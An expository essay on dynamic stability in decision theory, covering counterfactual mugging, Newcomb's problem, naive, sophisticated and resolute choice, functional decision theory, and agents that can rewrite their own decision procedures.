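# Dynamic stability in decision theory, and when an agent should refuse to update

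## Plans, observations and the wish to bind one's later self

Decision theory studies how an agent with given beliefs and desires ought to choose. Its standard models express the beliefs as probabilities and the desires as utilities, numbers that measure how much the agent values each outcome. They rank options by expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Many problems concern a single choice, but in others the agent forms a plan, learns something, and only then acts. Sometimes the plan that looked best beforehand looks bad after the agent learns more, even though the agent has made no mistake and wants the same things as before. An agent who foresees this has a reason to bind its later self by signing a contract or posting a bond. Dynamic stability, which the best-known decision theories lack, is the property of never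 having such a reason, because the later self will already do what the earlier one wants.

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before a given observation. Updating means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what the agent has observed, and choosing by the new ones. The usual rule is conditionalisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, when someone becomes certain of a proposition E to which she had given some positive probability, her new degree of belief in any proposition X should equal her old degree of belief in X conditional on E, which is P(X and E) divided by P(E). Someone who gives a fair die a 1/6 chance of showing a six, and then learns that the number is even, moves to 1/3. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, such as "take the umbrella if the sky is grey,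 leave it if the sky is clear". With two possible observations and two possible actions, there are four policies.

### Newcomb's problem and two ways to rank an act

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the expected value of what they would cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good an outcome the agent should expect on learning that she performs them, so it counts everything an act is evidence for, even what the act doesn't cause. The two rankings agree for most everyday choices.

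EDT and CDT recommend different choices when the situation contains a predictor, a party that forecasts what the agent would do and acts on the forecast. Newcomb's problem is the standard case. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take the opaque box alone, and nothing if it forecast that she would take both. The predictor has already made the forecast and is right, say, 99% of the time. Under EDT, one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000 and two boxes are worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000, so she should take one. Under CDT, she should take both, because her choice cannot now alter what the opaque box contains. Whatever the chance that the million is there, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking one. Schwarz (2021), in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a commentary on Arif Ahmed's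 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes this guaranteed surplus as the simplest argument for taking both.

### Counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem the agent observes nothing important between the forecast and the choice. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) described a problem in which she learns something important before choosing. A wholly trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands one way, the predictor asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands the other way, the predictor gives her a prize, but only if she would have handed over the $100 had it landed the first way. Nesov's prize was $10,000, so being willing to pay has an expected value of $4,950 before the toss. A common variant has a prize of $1,000, and the predictor asks for the money on heads.

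Take the variant, and treat dollars as utility. Only heads leaves the agent anything to decide, so she has two policies to compare, paying on heads and refusing on heads. Before she sees the coin their values are:

pay: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 1,000 = $450

refuse: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = $0

If someone now offers her a binding commitment to pay, she should take it and be willing to spend up to $450 on it. A CDT agent will agree as long as the predictor has not yet made the forecast, because the commitment then causes the forecast to be favourable to her.

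Suppose she makes no commitment, and the coin lands heads. She updates. The probability of heads rises from 0.5 to 1, the probability of tails falls from 0.5 to 0, and the same two sums become:

pay: 1 × (−100) + 0 × 1,000 = −$100

refuse: 1 × 0 + 0 × 0 = $0

The whole conflict sits in that one multiplication by zero. The agent has not changed her mind about the predictor's honesty or about what she would have received on tails, and she likes money as much as before. The $1,000 is still in the sum, with a weight of nothing. CDT and EDT agree here. Paying causes a loss of $100 and no gain, so CDT counts it as a loss. For EDT, her payment is still excellent evidence about what the predictor forecast, but the forecast affects her money only on tails, and she knows that the coin did not land tails. (An agent who suspects that she might be a simulation inside the predictor's forecasting procedure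 can reach a different answer under either theory. The usual statement of the problem assumes that she has no such suspicion.)

The predictor need not be perfect. If the forecast is correct with probability q, a payer can expect 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × q × 1,000. A refuser sometimes receives the prize because the predictor errs, and can expect 0.5 × (1 − q) × 1,000. Paying is the better policy whenever q exceeds 0.55, so a moderately good judge of character could set up the same conflict at these stakes.

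The conflict arises only if the payoff depends in some way on the forecast. Suppose instead that the agent receives $1,000 on tails no matter what she would have done on heads. Before the toss, refusing has an expected value of $500 and paying has one of $450, so she prefers to refuse, and she still does after the toss. Ordinary problems work the same way. A decision tree, the diagram theorists use for successive choices and chance events, assigns each path an outcome that depends only on what happens along that path. The best plan for the whole tree therefore combines the best plans for its branches, and discarding a branch that did not occur cannot change what is best in the branch that did.

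The contrast explains why counterfactual mugging does not contradict a result of the economist Peter Hammond. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hammond showed that only a fully Bayesian agent, one who maximises expected utility and conditionalises, can plan to follow whichever path through a decision tree looks best at the start. The predictor violates the condition on which this result depends, because what the agent would do on heads determines what she receives on tails.

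### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

What an agent does about such a conflict depends on how she plans. McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) traces the distinction between myopic (or naive) and sophisticated choice to an article by the economist Robert Strotz, and defends a rival to both, resolute choice. The usual illustration is Ulysses. He would most like to sail past the Sirens unbound, hear them, and go home. His second choice is to go home after the humiliation of being tied to the mast, and his last is to stay on the island for ever. He also knows that once he hears the song he will want to stay.

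A naive chooser assumes that every path through the decision tree is open to her and sets out on the best one. Naive Ulysses leaves himself unbound, intending to sail on, and ends up on the island. A sophisticated chooser works backwards. She predicts what she will want to do at the last choice point, treats that as settled, and picks the best of the paths that remain, so sophisticated Ulysses has himself tied up. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and keeps to it. Resoluteness would not help Ulysses, because the song changes his desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, resolute and sophisticated choice differ only in cases without such a change.

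Counterfactual mugging involves no such change, and the three choosers differ in how they handle it. Suppose the agent hears the rules before the toss. The naive chooser plans to pay, because that policy is worth $450. If the coin lands heads, she reconsiders, sees a pure loss, and keeps her money. The predictor foresaw this, so she receives nothing on tails either, and her expected payoff is $0. The sophisticated chooser knows from the start that she would refuse on heads, so she doesn't regard paying as an available plan. She plans to refuse, does refuse, and expects $0. The resolute chooser plans to pay and does.

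Nesov mentions a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if she does not give the predictor the $100 when asked. With the contract in force, refusing on heads costs her $1,000 and paying costs her $100, so she will pay under any theory on which people prefer small losses to large ones.

| Chooser | Plan before the toss | Act on heads | True expected value | Buys the contract? |
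|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pay | Refuse | $0 | No, she trusts herself to pay |
| Sophisticated | Refuse | Refuse | $0 without the contract | Yes, at any price below $450 |
| Resolute | Pay | Pay | $450 | No, she would pay anyway |

Economists use this demand for commitment as a test. In Le Yaouanq's model, sophisticated people predict their later choices correctly and choose exactly the right commitments, while naive people underestimate how often they will deviate from their plans.

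The resolute chooser does best, but her conduct is also the hardest to make sense of. If the coin lands heads, she hands over $100 even though she prefers to keep it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that choosing against one's preferences to honour a plan seems to defy the notion of preference. If she cares about keeping her word, that concern belongs in the description of the outcomes, and she is then not choosing against her preferences. If instead her earlier resolution has somehow fixed her conduct, she has no free choice at the later "choice point". McClennen's defenders and critics still disagree about which reading he intended.

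Resolute choice also requires an earlier plan to stick to, and the agent in Nesov's original story has none. She learns of the game only when the predictor appears, after the coin has been tossed, so she had no chance to adopt a plan or sign a contract beforehand. Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes further than resolute choice here, because under UDT the agent follows the policy that is best by her prior, whether or not she ever adopted it.

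### Consistency, stability and self-recommendation

Writers on counterfactual mugging often call CDT and EDT dynamically inconsistent because agents who follow them would commit to paying but refuse when the time comes. A philosopher of dynamic choice can object that this charge is false. Under sophisticated choice, the standard theory in that field, an agent who keeps her $100 has not departed from any plan, because she never planned to pay.

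The objection succeeds if dynamic consistency means that an agent carries out the plans it actually makes. In that sense the naive chooser is inconsistent and the other two are consistent. But critics of CDT and EDT mean dynamic stability, which sophisticated choice lacks. The sophisticated chooser does want to commit, even though she regards a mere promise to herself as futile. When she is offered a device that works, such as Nesov's contract, she buys it.

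The definition of stability has to include the agent's reason for declining to commit. The naive chooser turns the contract down, which looks like stability, but she does so only because she is wrong about what she will do. A cleaner test compares an agent with a resolute version of itself. If the two act alike in every problem, commitments can add nothing and the agent is stable. Both the naive and the sophisticated chooser fail this test, since each refuses to pay on heads, where her resolute counterpart pays. The test doesn't establish whether failing it is a defect, so a defender of sophisticated choice can accept that the sophisticated chooser is unstable and ask what is wrong with that.

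A decision theory recommends itself if an agent who uses it to choose among decision theories finds it among the permissible options. Self-recommendation can differ from stability, depending on which theories are available. Suppose that before the toss, the sophisticated chooser could adopt a theory identical to her own except that it requires her to pay counterfactual muggers. She would adopt it, so her theory does not recommend itself. If the only alternatives did worse than her own theory in all other problems, she might keep her theory and still wish she could bind herself by contract in this one. Philosophers have studied self-recommendation mainly for single choices. It is less clear whether sophisticated or resolute choice recommends itself when the options are whole theories of planning, partly because resolute choice can be understood in more than one way.

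Schwarz uses "dynamic consistency" in yet another way, for the principle that an agent can rationally choose a plan in advance if and only if the agent can rationally carry it out step by step. He shows that CDT can violate this principle even when no relevant news arrives between the steps. In Ahmed's example, Newcomb Insurance, the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing inside the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

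| Plan | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

An agent who uses CDT to choose a whole plan would never bet on "right". Taking one box and betting "right" does worse than taking two and betting "wrong", whatever the forecast was, and taking two and betting "right" does worse than taking one and betting "wrong". Yet once she has chosen her boxes, "right" is the better bet if she trusts the predictor. Schwarz adds an option to toss a coin that the predictor cannot foresee. On the version of CDT he favours, an agent could then rationally plan to toss the coin and bet "wrong", but when she makes the decisions one at a time, she should take one box and bet "right". He attributes the mismatch to the fact that she never controls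 both choices at once.

### When the preferences themselves shift

Other conflicts between earlier and later selves, including the most familiar ones, arise because preferences change as the moment of choice approaches. Someone who sets an alarm for six and silences it at six has learned nothing overnight, but now wants sleep more, relative to getting up, than they did the night before. McClennen notes that the technical parts of Strotz's article mostly concern this special case, in which an agent overvalues consumption in the near future relative to later consumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* lists such present-biased preferences among the sources of dynamic choice problems. The best-known model of these preferences is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply at first as the delay increases, then more gently.

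Collins, in *Sophisticated present bias*, describes the typical reversal, in which an agent prefers a larger, later payment until the smaller one is available immediately, and then takes the smaller one. A simplified form of hyperbolic discounting reproduces this. Suppose each period of delay multiplies a payment's value by 0.95, and any payment that isn't immediate loses a further 5%. The agent can have $100 next period or $110 the period after. Today, the $100 is worth 100 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 and the $110 is worth 110 × 0.95 × 0.95² = 94.31, so the agent plans to wait. One period later, the $100 is immediate and worth the full $100, while the $110 is worth 110 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 99.28, so the agent takes the $100.

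Without the extra 5% penalty, the agent's preference does not reverse. The agent then discounts exponentially, by the same proportion for every period, and prefers the $110 both in advance (99.28 against 95) and when the $100 falls due (104.50 against 100). The conflict in counterfactual mugging cannot be removed this way, because it does not depend on delay. The coin toss and the request for money can come within the same minute. Even a perfectly patient agent with fixed desires faces the conflict, since it arises from a change in the probability of tails.

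An observer who sees only that someone planned one thing and did another may not be able to tell whether she learned something new or has time-inconsistent preferences. *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) examines this problem in experiments that ask people for a choice in advance and again later, when they may have received new information. Usually, the new information is a good reason to revise. Someone who planned a picnic and cancels when she hears a forecast of rain does what her earlier self would have told her to do. The agent facing the counterfactual mugger also revises on good information, following the standard rule without error, but her earlier self would have paid up to $450 to stop her.

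## The argument that a rational agent should not need commitments

### When updating is harmless

In most decisions an agent can update on whatever she observes, and her earlier self will have no complaint. The reason lies in how a policy gets its value. For each observation o, take its prior probability P(o) and multiply it by U(o, a), the expected utility, given o, of the action a that the policy assigns to o. The prior expected utility of the policy is the sum of these products:

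EU(policy) = P(o₁) × U(o₁, a₁) + P(o₂) × U(o₂, a₂) + …

Suppose that neither P(o₁) nor U(o₁, a₁) depends on what the policy does at the other observations, and that the same holds for every other term. Then the agent can maximise the sum one term at a time, and the best actions for each observation together make up the best policy. P(o₁) does not affect which action is best at o₁, because it multiplies the utility of every candidate by the same positive number. Updating on o₁ replaces that factor with 1 and the factors in all the other terms with 0. The same action is still best, so an agent who updates carries out the plan that was best by her prior.

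In the umbrella example, taking the umbrella is worth 8 under a grey sky and 5 under a clear one, and leaving it is worth 2 and 10 respectively. If the chance of a grey sky is 0.4, always taking it has an expected value of 6.2, never taking it 6.8, taking it only under a clear sky 3.8, and taking it only under a grey sky 9.2. Someone who looks out of the window and then does what seems best follows the last of these policies without comparing all four. She also gains by looking, since her best expected value would otherwise be 6.8.

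Counterfactual mugging violates the condition because the action at heads affects both the heads term and the tails term of the sum, and updating on heads removes the tails term.

A predictor can also break the condition by making the probability of an observation depend on the policy. Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem works this way, and Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give a version with figures. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she agrees to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Her two policies are worth:

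pay on arrival: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −$10,990

refuse on arrival: 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × (−1,000,000) = −$990,000

Once she is in the city, she updates on being there, so the desert outcomes drop out of her expected utility calculation and paying only loses her $1,000. She refuses under both CDT and EDT. Because she can foresee this, she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost always leaves her in the desert.

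When the condition fails, free information can leave an agent worse off. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor puts $1 million in one box only if it predicts that she would leave the $1,000 in the other after seeing both full. An EDT agent who sees two full boxes takes both. If she could wear a blindfold, and the predictor knew it, she would face the ordinary problem and take only one. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, she can expect $990,000 with the blindfold and $11,000 without it, so she should be willing to pay a great deal for it. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT, since economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something.

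### The older argument about risk

Economists had found the same conflict without any predictor, in agents whose preferences violate expected utility theory. *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2010) gives an example with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are amber and the other 60 are blue and green in unknown proportions. The agent is averse to unknown odds and judges each option by the least favourable composition of the urn. Someone draws a ball. If it is green, the agent wins a prize of 1 whatever she does. If not, she learns this and then bets on amber or blue, again for a prize of 1.

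Before the draw she prefers the plan of betting on blue. It wins on blue or green, which has a known chance of 2/3, while the plan of betting on amber might have a chance of only 1/3. After learning that the ball is not green, she prefers amber, which is sure to have at least a 1/3 chance, while there may be no blue balls at all. Suppose she is also offered a safe option at the start that pays 1/2 on amber or blue and 1 on green, for a worst-case value of 1/2. A naive chooser declines it, intending to bet on blue, but ends up with the amber plan, worth 1/3 by her original standard. A sophisticated chooser takes the safe option. A resolute chooser bets on blue and has a 2/3 chance of winning.

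The agent's attitude to uncertainty links the branches in this example. Betting on blue is attractive because, together with the prize for green, it makes a gamble with known odds. For an expected-utility maximiser who updates in the usual way, the choice between amber and blue doesn't depend on what green pays, so the conflict cannot arise. In counterfactual mugging, the agent maximises expected utility, but the predictor links the branches.

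Strotz, writing in 1956 about changing tastes, recommended sophisticated choice, in which an agent who foresees such a conflict chooses "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow" (quoted by Siniscalchi). Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, reports that Strotz thought no one could stick to the original plan without some device to hold her to it.

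According to Hammond's 1988 result, only an expected-utility maximiser can always keep to her prior plan while ignoring branches that did not occur. Economists call ignoring those branches consequentialism. Anyone who thinks that other attitudes to risk are rational therefore has to give up either always keeping to the plan or consequentialism. Some economists kept consequentialism and accepted sophisticated choice. Mark Machina and McClennen instead gave up consequentialism, and argued that an agent can keep to her plan without Strotz's commitment device.

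Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She cares for them equally and would rather toss a coin than choose between them. She announces that heads means Abigail, and the coin lands heads. Benjamin then points out that she prefers a toss to giving the treat outright, and asks her to toss again. She refuses, and most people think she is right to, since Benjamin has had his chance. Her reason depends on what would have happened if the coin had landed tails, though she now knows it did not.

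Wakker describes resolute choice as a procedure in which the agent lists every policy, works out the probabilities of the outcomes under each, chooses the best set of probabilities, and follows the corresponding policy throughout. He points out a consequence that defenders of resolute choice had mostly missed, which is that an agent may be unable to rank her present options without settling what she would have done in a situation that never arose. Suppose she will face one of two choice points, each with probability 1/2, and at either one can take $40 or an even chance of $100. On one common model of people's attitudes to risk, taking the $40 at both points scores 25.7, gambling at both scores 24.2, and taking it at one and gambling at the other scores 23.9. If she reaches the first point, she should therefore take the $40 if she would have taken it at the second, and gamble if she would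 have gambled there. Wakker regards this as a drawback, since an agent's present decision could depend on everything that might have happened in her past. Machina suggested that she may ignore possibilities from long ago once their influence has faded.

David Gauthier developed a related view in his work on promises and threats. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994) he held that an agent should honour an assurance if she does better by giving and honouring it than she would have by giving none. Yudkowsky and Soares list him among the forerunners of their theory, but his test is weaker than theirs. The hitchhiker passes it by paying, because she ends up alive and $1,000 poorer instead of dead. Paying fails the test in counterfactual mugging if the agent applies it after the coin has landed heads, since she would be $100 worse off than if she had never planned to pay.

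### The argument, premise by premise

Critics of CDT and EDT carry the case for resolute choice over to problems with predictors. Applied to counterfactual mugging, their argument runs:

1. Before the toss, the agent would pay to bind her later self to hand over the $100.
2. Between then and the request for money, her values do not change and she makes no error of reasoning.
3. Her earlier and later verdicts on paying therefore conflict, and one of them is mistaken.
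4. The earlier verdict is the correct one and should govern what she does.

If all this is right, a rational agent pays on heads whether or not she has signed a contract, so she has no use for commitments. Yudkowsky and Soares summarize the argument by saying that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had precommitted.

The first two premises follow from the way the problem is set up, but the third is more doubtful. Someone may sensibly decline a lottery ticket in the morning and just as sensibly wish she had it that evening, after hearing the winning number. In counterfactual mugging, the agent also disagrees with her earlier self less than the argument suggests. Before the toss, she already accepts that if the coin lands heads, paying will cost her $100 and bring her nothing. Her earlier and later selves disagree only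 about whether the $1,000 on tails should still count once she knows the coin landed heads. To show that this is a mistake, the critic needs the further principle that a rational agent never foreseeably does what she would earlier have paid to prevent.

One reason to accept such a principle is that an agent who breaks it can waste money. Suppose the sophisticated chooser buys the contract for $200. She then ends up with −$300 on heads and $800 on tails. A resolute chooser, who pays without a contract, ends up with −$100 and $1,000. The sophisticated chooser is $200 worse off however the coin falls, and she could have avoided this by declining the contract and paying anyway. (Merely refusing to pay is not wasteful in this sense. On heads the refuser is $100 better off than the payer.)

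Even if the conflict is a fault, the agent could remove it by changing her earlier verdict to match the later one. She would then refuse to pay on heads and also decline a free contract to pay. No one in the dispute recommends this. Before the forecast, a CDT agent can see that the contract would cause a prediction worth $450 to her, so declining it would be foolish. If the two verdicts must agree, then, there is more reason to revise the later one.

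The obvious objection is that the later self knows everything the earlier self knew and also knows how the coin landed, and people should generally defer to better-informed versions of themselves. A defender of the argument can reply that the derivation above explains why they should. When the terms of the sum are separate, the earlier self would choose to let the later one act on what she learns, as the person with the umbrella would. That justification no longer applies when a predictor links the terms, because the earlier self would then not delegate the decision. But the later self can still ask why she needs permission, since she knows what each of her acts will bring and one of them leaves her with $100 more.

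A defender of sophisticated choice would answer instead that it is hard to find a step at which the sophisticated chooser goes wrong. The extra $200 is then like the price of a lock, except that she pays it because of her own later self rather than thieves. Siniscalchi defends a related choice that economists often call paradoxical, which is that a sophisticated agent with inconsistent preferences may turn down free information. He argues that this makes sense when we consider her preferences over whole decision trees, because the information may come with later options that she would rather not have.

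This defence works best when the agent can commit itself in advance. The agent in Nesov's original story and the hitchhiker in the desert have no way to do so. In *Binding and its Consequences* (2010), Christopher Meacham argues that philosophers should reject the suggestion that a decision rule is blameless if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. A defender of sophisticated choice has to insist that such agents are unlucky rather than irrational.

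### Does rationality reach across time?

A more radical objection is that an agent's attitudes at different times need not fit together at all. According to Brian Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), what an agent should believe and do depends on her perspective on the world, which consists of her present mental state. On this view, her past states have no direct bearing on what she should do, so her earlier wish to bind herself has no authority now. An agent who is certain of heads and wants money should therefore keep her $100, and the last premise of the argument fails, as does the principle behind the third.

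In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) replies to Hedden that norms over time, such as conditionalisation, govern how one state of mind should develop into the next, and the agent need not be able to consult the earlier state. He thinks the time-slice view appeals partly because people picture an agent who wakes up, looks for her previous beliefs, and wonders why she should adopt those instead of someone else's. He imagines a creature stitched together from one-second segments of different rational people in random order. Each segment may be perfectly coherent, but nobody would call the whole creature a rational agent. In a more ordinary example, someone watches two apples go into an empty box and one come out. She should believe that one is left, and Schwarz argues that this verdict relies on a connection between what she saw first and what she believes later.

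Schwarz adds a betting argument. Suppose a woman builds a perfect duplicate of herself, and her evidence then fits the original and the duplicate equally well. If she lets her confidence that she is the original drop to one half, a bookmaker can exploit her. On Monday he sells her, for $0.90, a ticket that pays $1 if she ever went to school. On Saturday he buys it back for $0.60, so she is certain to lose $0.30. Schwarz concludes that she should stay confident that she is the original, even though her current evidence is neutral.

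If Schwarz is right, Hedden's view is too permissive, but that isn't enough to support the argument from instability. Schwarz's paper is about belief, and its main principle is that an agent should not revise a belief on news that she previously regarded as irrelevant to it. In counterfactual mugging, seeing the coin is directly relevant to how it landed, and by her prior the agent should become certain of heads. One can therefore accept demanding norms on how beliefs develop over time and still hold that she should keep her money if the coin lands heads. The critic needs a separate norm connecting plans with later acts.

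### Newcomb Insurance and the limits of control

Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance tests such a norm in a case where nothing relevant happens between the choices. The agent chooses her boxes and then bets on whether the predictor foresaw her choice. As the payoff table showed, every plan with a bet on "right" does worse than some plan with a bet on "wrong".

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz considers an agent who trusts the predictor and so knows that she will bet on "right" at the second stage. If she is set on taking one box, she expects $125 and thinks switching to two would bring $100 from the boxes but lose $75 on the bet, for a total of $25. If she is set on taking two boxes, she expects $25 and thinks switching to one would leave her with −$75. Either choice makes sense to her once she has settled on it. But an agent who ends up with one box and a bet on "right"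 knows all along that two boxes and a bet on "wrong" would have paid $175.

Ahmed uses this case to attack the main argument for taking both boxes in the original problem. That argument assumes that an agent should not choose an act if she knows that some identifiable alternative would leave her better off. Ahmed says that whatever supports this principle for single acts supports it equally for sequences of acts. Since CDT violates the principle for sequences, a causal decision theorist cannot appeal to it for single acts.

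Schwarz denies that accepting or rejecting one of the two principles requires doing the same with the other. On this view, an agent should make the most of the situation she is in, and at each stage she controls only her present act. For this purpose, her later acts are like someone else's. Two people who defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma would both have done better by cooperating, but neither could have brought that about alone. The sophisticated chooser who pays for a contract can give the same answer. She would have been better off declining it and paying on heads, but when she was offered the contract, she could not make her later self pay without it.

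The ability to bind oneself can even do harm, as Schwarz explains in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* using the variant in which the agent may toss a coin. On the version of CDT he prefers, she gets $125 if she makes her two choices one at a time. If she could fix both at once, she could no longer settle on taking one box, because she would see that taking two boxes and betting on "wrong" would then be better. Her only rational plan would be to toss the coin and bet on "wrong", which pays an average of $125 if the opaque box is full and $25 if it is empty. The two cases are equally likely because the predictor can only guess. She can therefore expect only $75, so she should turn down the power to bind herself.

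This makes Newcomb Insurance a poor example of the conflict in counterfactual mugging. Refusing to update would not help, since the agent has no relevant news to ignore. An EDT agent takes one box and bets on "right" whether she chooses step by step or picks a whole plan. The mismatch arises because a CDT agent holds the forecast fixed when she evaluates her options. Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* discusses a related kind of instability, in which a theory's advice changes as the agent makes up her mind. EDT is stable in that sense, though an EDT agent still wants to bind herself before a counterfactual mugging.

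How far CDT agents depart from their plans also depends on the version of CDT. On a permissive version, an agent may choose any self-supporting option, meaning one that has the best expected consequences assuming she chooses it. Schwarz proves that, given some assumptions about what she knows of her later choices, such an agent may carry out any plan she could rationally have chosen. He prefers a stricter version, on which she must choose the best self-supporting option, but his result does not hold for that version. In one of his examples, an agent decides whether to press each of two buttons. The only plan she can rationally choose is to press both, which pays $10. Once she has pressed the first, leaving the second alone becomes a better self-supporting option, which pays $12.

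Gallow put a harder case to Schwarz in a comment. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next in the cycle. A reliable predictor has left the box she will end up with empty, and has put $100 in the next one and a bill for $100 in the remaining one. Let x be her confidence that she will keep her first choice. According to CDT, keeping it is worth 100x − 100 and exchanging it is worth 100x − 60, so she should exchange whatever x is. She could have foreseen that she would pay $60 and end up with an empty box, when she could have had an empty box for nothing. Schwarz answered that she may begin in a state of rational indecision, and that learning how it is resolved gives her new information, but he admitted that the case worried him.

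The appeal to control looks less convincing here than in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where the loss arises between two people with different interests. The agent with the three boxes has the same interests throughout and still pays $60 for nothing. Schwarz can consistently say that she is one person over time, as he does in his paper on belief, and that she controls only one stage at a time. But his account then explains why a rational agent may make a series of choices that is certain to waste money, which is what the critic objects to.

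### Whether a theory should recommend itself

The argument from instability can also be applied to whole theories. Yudkowsky and Soares say we should expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use. Their functional decision theory (FDT) is meant to do so. An FDT agent treats her choice as the output of a fixed function that the predictor's model of her also computes, and picks the output that goes with the best outcome. She pays the driver in the city and takes one box even when she can see the million. CDT recommends that an agent stop using it for future problems of this kind. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this and hold that inconsistency over time can be rational. Yudkowsky and Soares give CDT credit for revealing its own flaws, but answer that a theory which advises its users to replace it as soon as possible is a weak candidate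 for the true theory of rational choice.

Causal decision theorists can reply that a CDT agent who would convert to one-boxing before the predictor makes a forecast is responding to a bribe. A predictor could reward any theory, and agents would then have reason to adopt it. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe "alphabetical decision theory", on which an agent picks whichever action comes first in the alphabet. If a reliable predictor gave a fortune to people who follow this rule and punished everyone else, a sensible agent would adopt it if she could, but that would not make it rational to choose careers or medicines alphabetically.

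A theory also cannot be correct just because it recommends itself. An alphabetical decision theorist, who picks whichever option comes first alphabetically, would choose her own theory if she had to choose by name among alphabetical, causal, evidential and functional decision theory. At most, a theory's failure to recommend itself needs explaining.

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that no theory does best in every possible problem, and they limit their claim to fair ones. Roughly, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on which boxes the agent will take, whether she follows CDT, EDT or a rule of choosing the first option alphabetically. Anyone who predictably takes one box finds the million, so in their view agents do worse because they take two boxes, not because of how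 they reason. They add that what an agent would bind herself to do is not arbitrary. Suppose smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. A CDT agent would bind herself in advance to take one box in Newcomb's problem, because that improves her chance of getting the million. She would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because that would do nothing about the lesion.

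They have no precise definition of fairness, and they explain why one is hard to find. Suppose a problem penalises anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent. The outcome depends only on behaviour, yet that agent always loses, while others may win. One would like to compare her result with a CDT agent's result in a matching problem that uses a copy of him instead, but it is unclear how to construct the matching problem in general. Until someone does, either side can dismiss an inconvenient case, critics by calling it a bribe and defenders of FDT by calling it unfair.

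Yudkowsky and Soares rest most of their case on results. They say their argument from commitment has force because FDT agents end up with more of what they want, and that they would endorse binding oneself if that were needed to get those results. A defender of CDT can agree that it is better to be an FDT agent and still deny that the agent acts rationally when the coin lands heads. CDT's failure to recommend itself is also only partial, because a CDT agent who could rewrite herself would stop using CDT for future problems but keep using it for any Newcomb-like problem already in progress.

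## What an agent can repair by rewriting itself, and when it must do so

An agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure can bind itself without a contract or a third party. A program might edit its code, and a person might make a resolution she cannot break. The agent decides whether to make the change using the theory it holds at the time, and under that theory, a change may be very valuable at first but worthless an hour later.

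In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagined people who have evolved the power to make irrevocable resolutions. Suppose a CDT agent with this power will face Newcomb's problem, and the predictor will examine the agent tomorrow. Resolving today to take one box will cause the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If the predictor is perfect, the resolution is worth $999,000, because an unresolved CDT agent would take both boxes and get $1,000. If the predictor examined the agent yesterday, the same resolution cannot affect the opaque box and forfeits the $1,000 in the other box, so the agent should refuse to make it.

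### Two copies and four steps

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) made the same point with a copy of the agent in place of the predictor. They were answering an objection to their own research that designers of artificial agents need not find the right decision theory, because an intelligent system would notice and correct the faults in a bad one. They replied that it would correct only some of them.

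In their example, the agent is a deterministic program that will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Its payoffs are:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

The copy's payoffs mirror these. Events take place in four steps:

- t=1: the agent may rewrite itself.
- t=2: someone copies the agent.
- t=3: the agent and the copy may each rewrite themselves.
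- t=4: they play, without having communicated.

Suppose the agent uses CDT at t=1. If it doesn't rewrite itself, there will be two CDT agents at t=4, both will defect, and the agent will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate, its copy will have the new program too, both will cooperate, and the agent will get 2. Because rewriting itself causes the copy to cooperate, a CDT agent takes this gain into account and rewrites itself.

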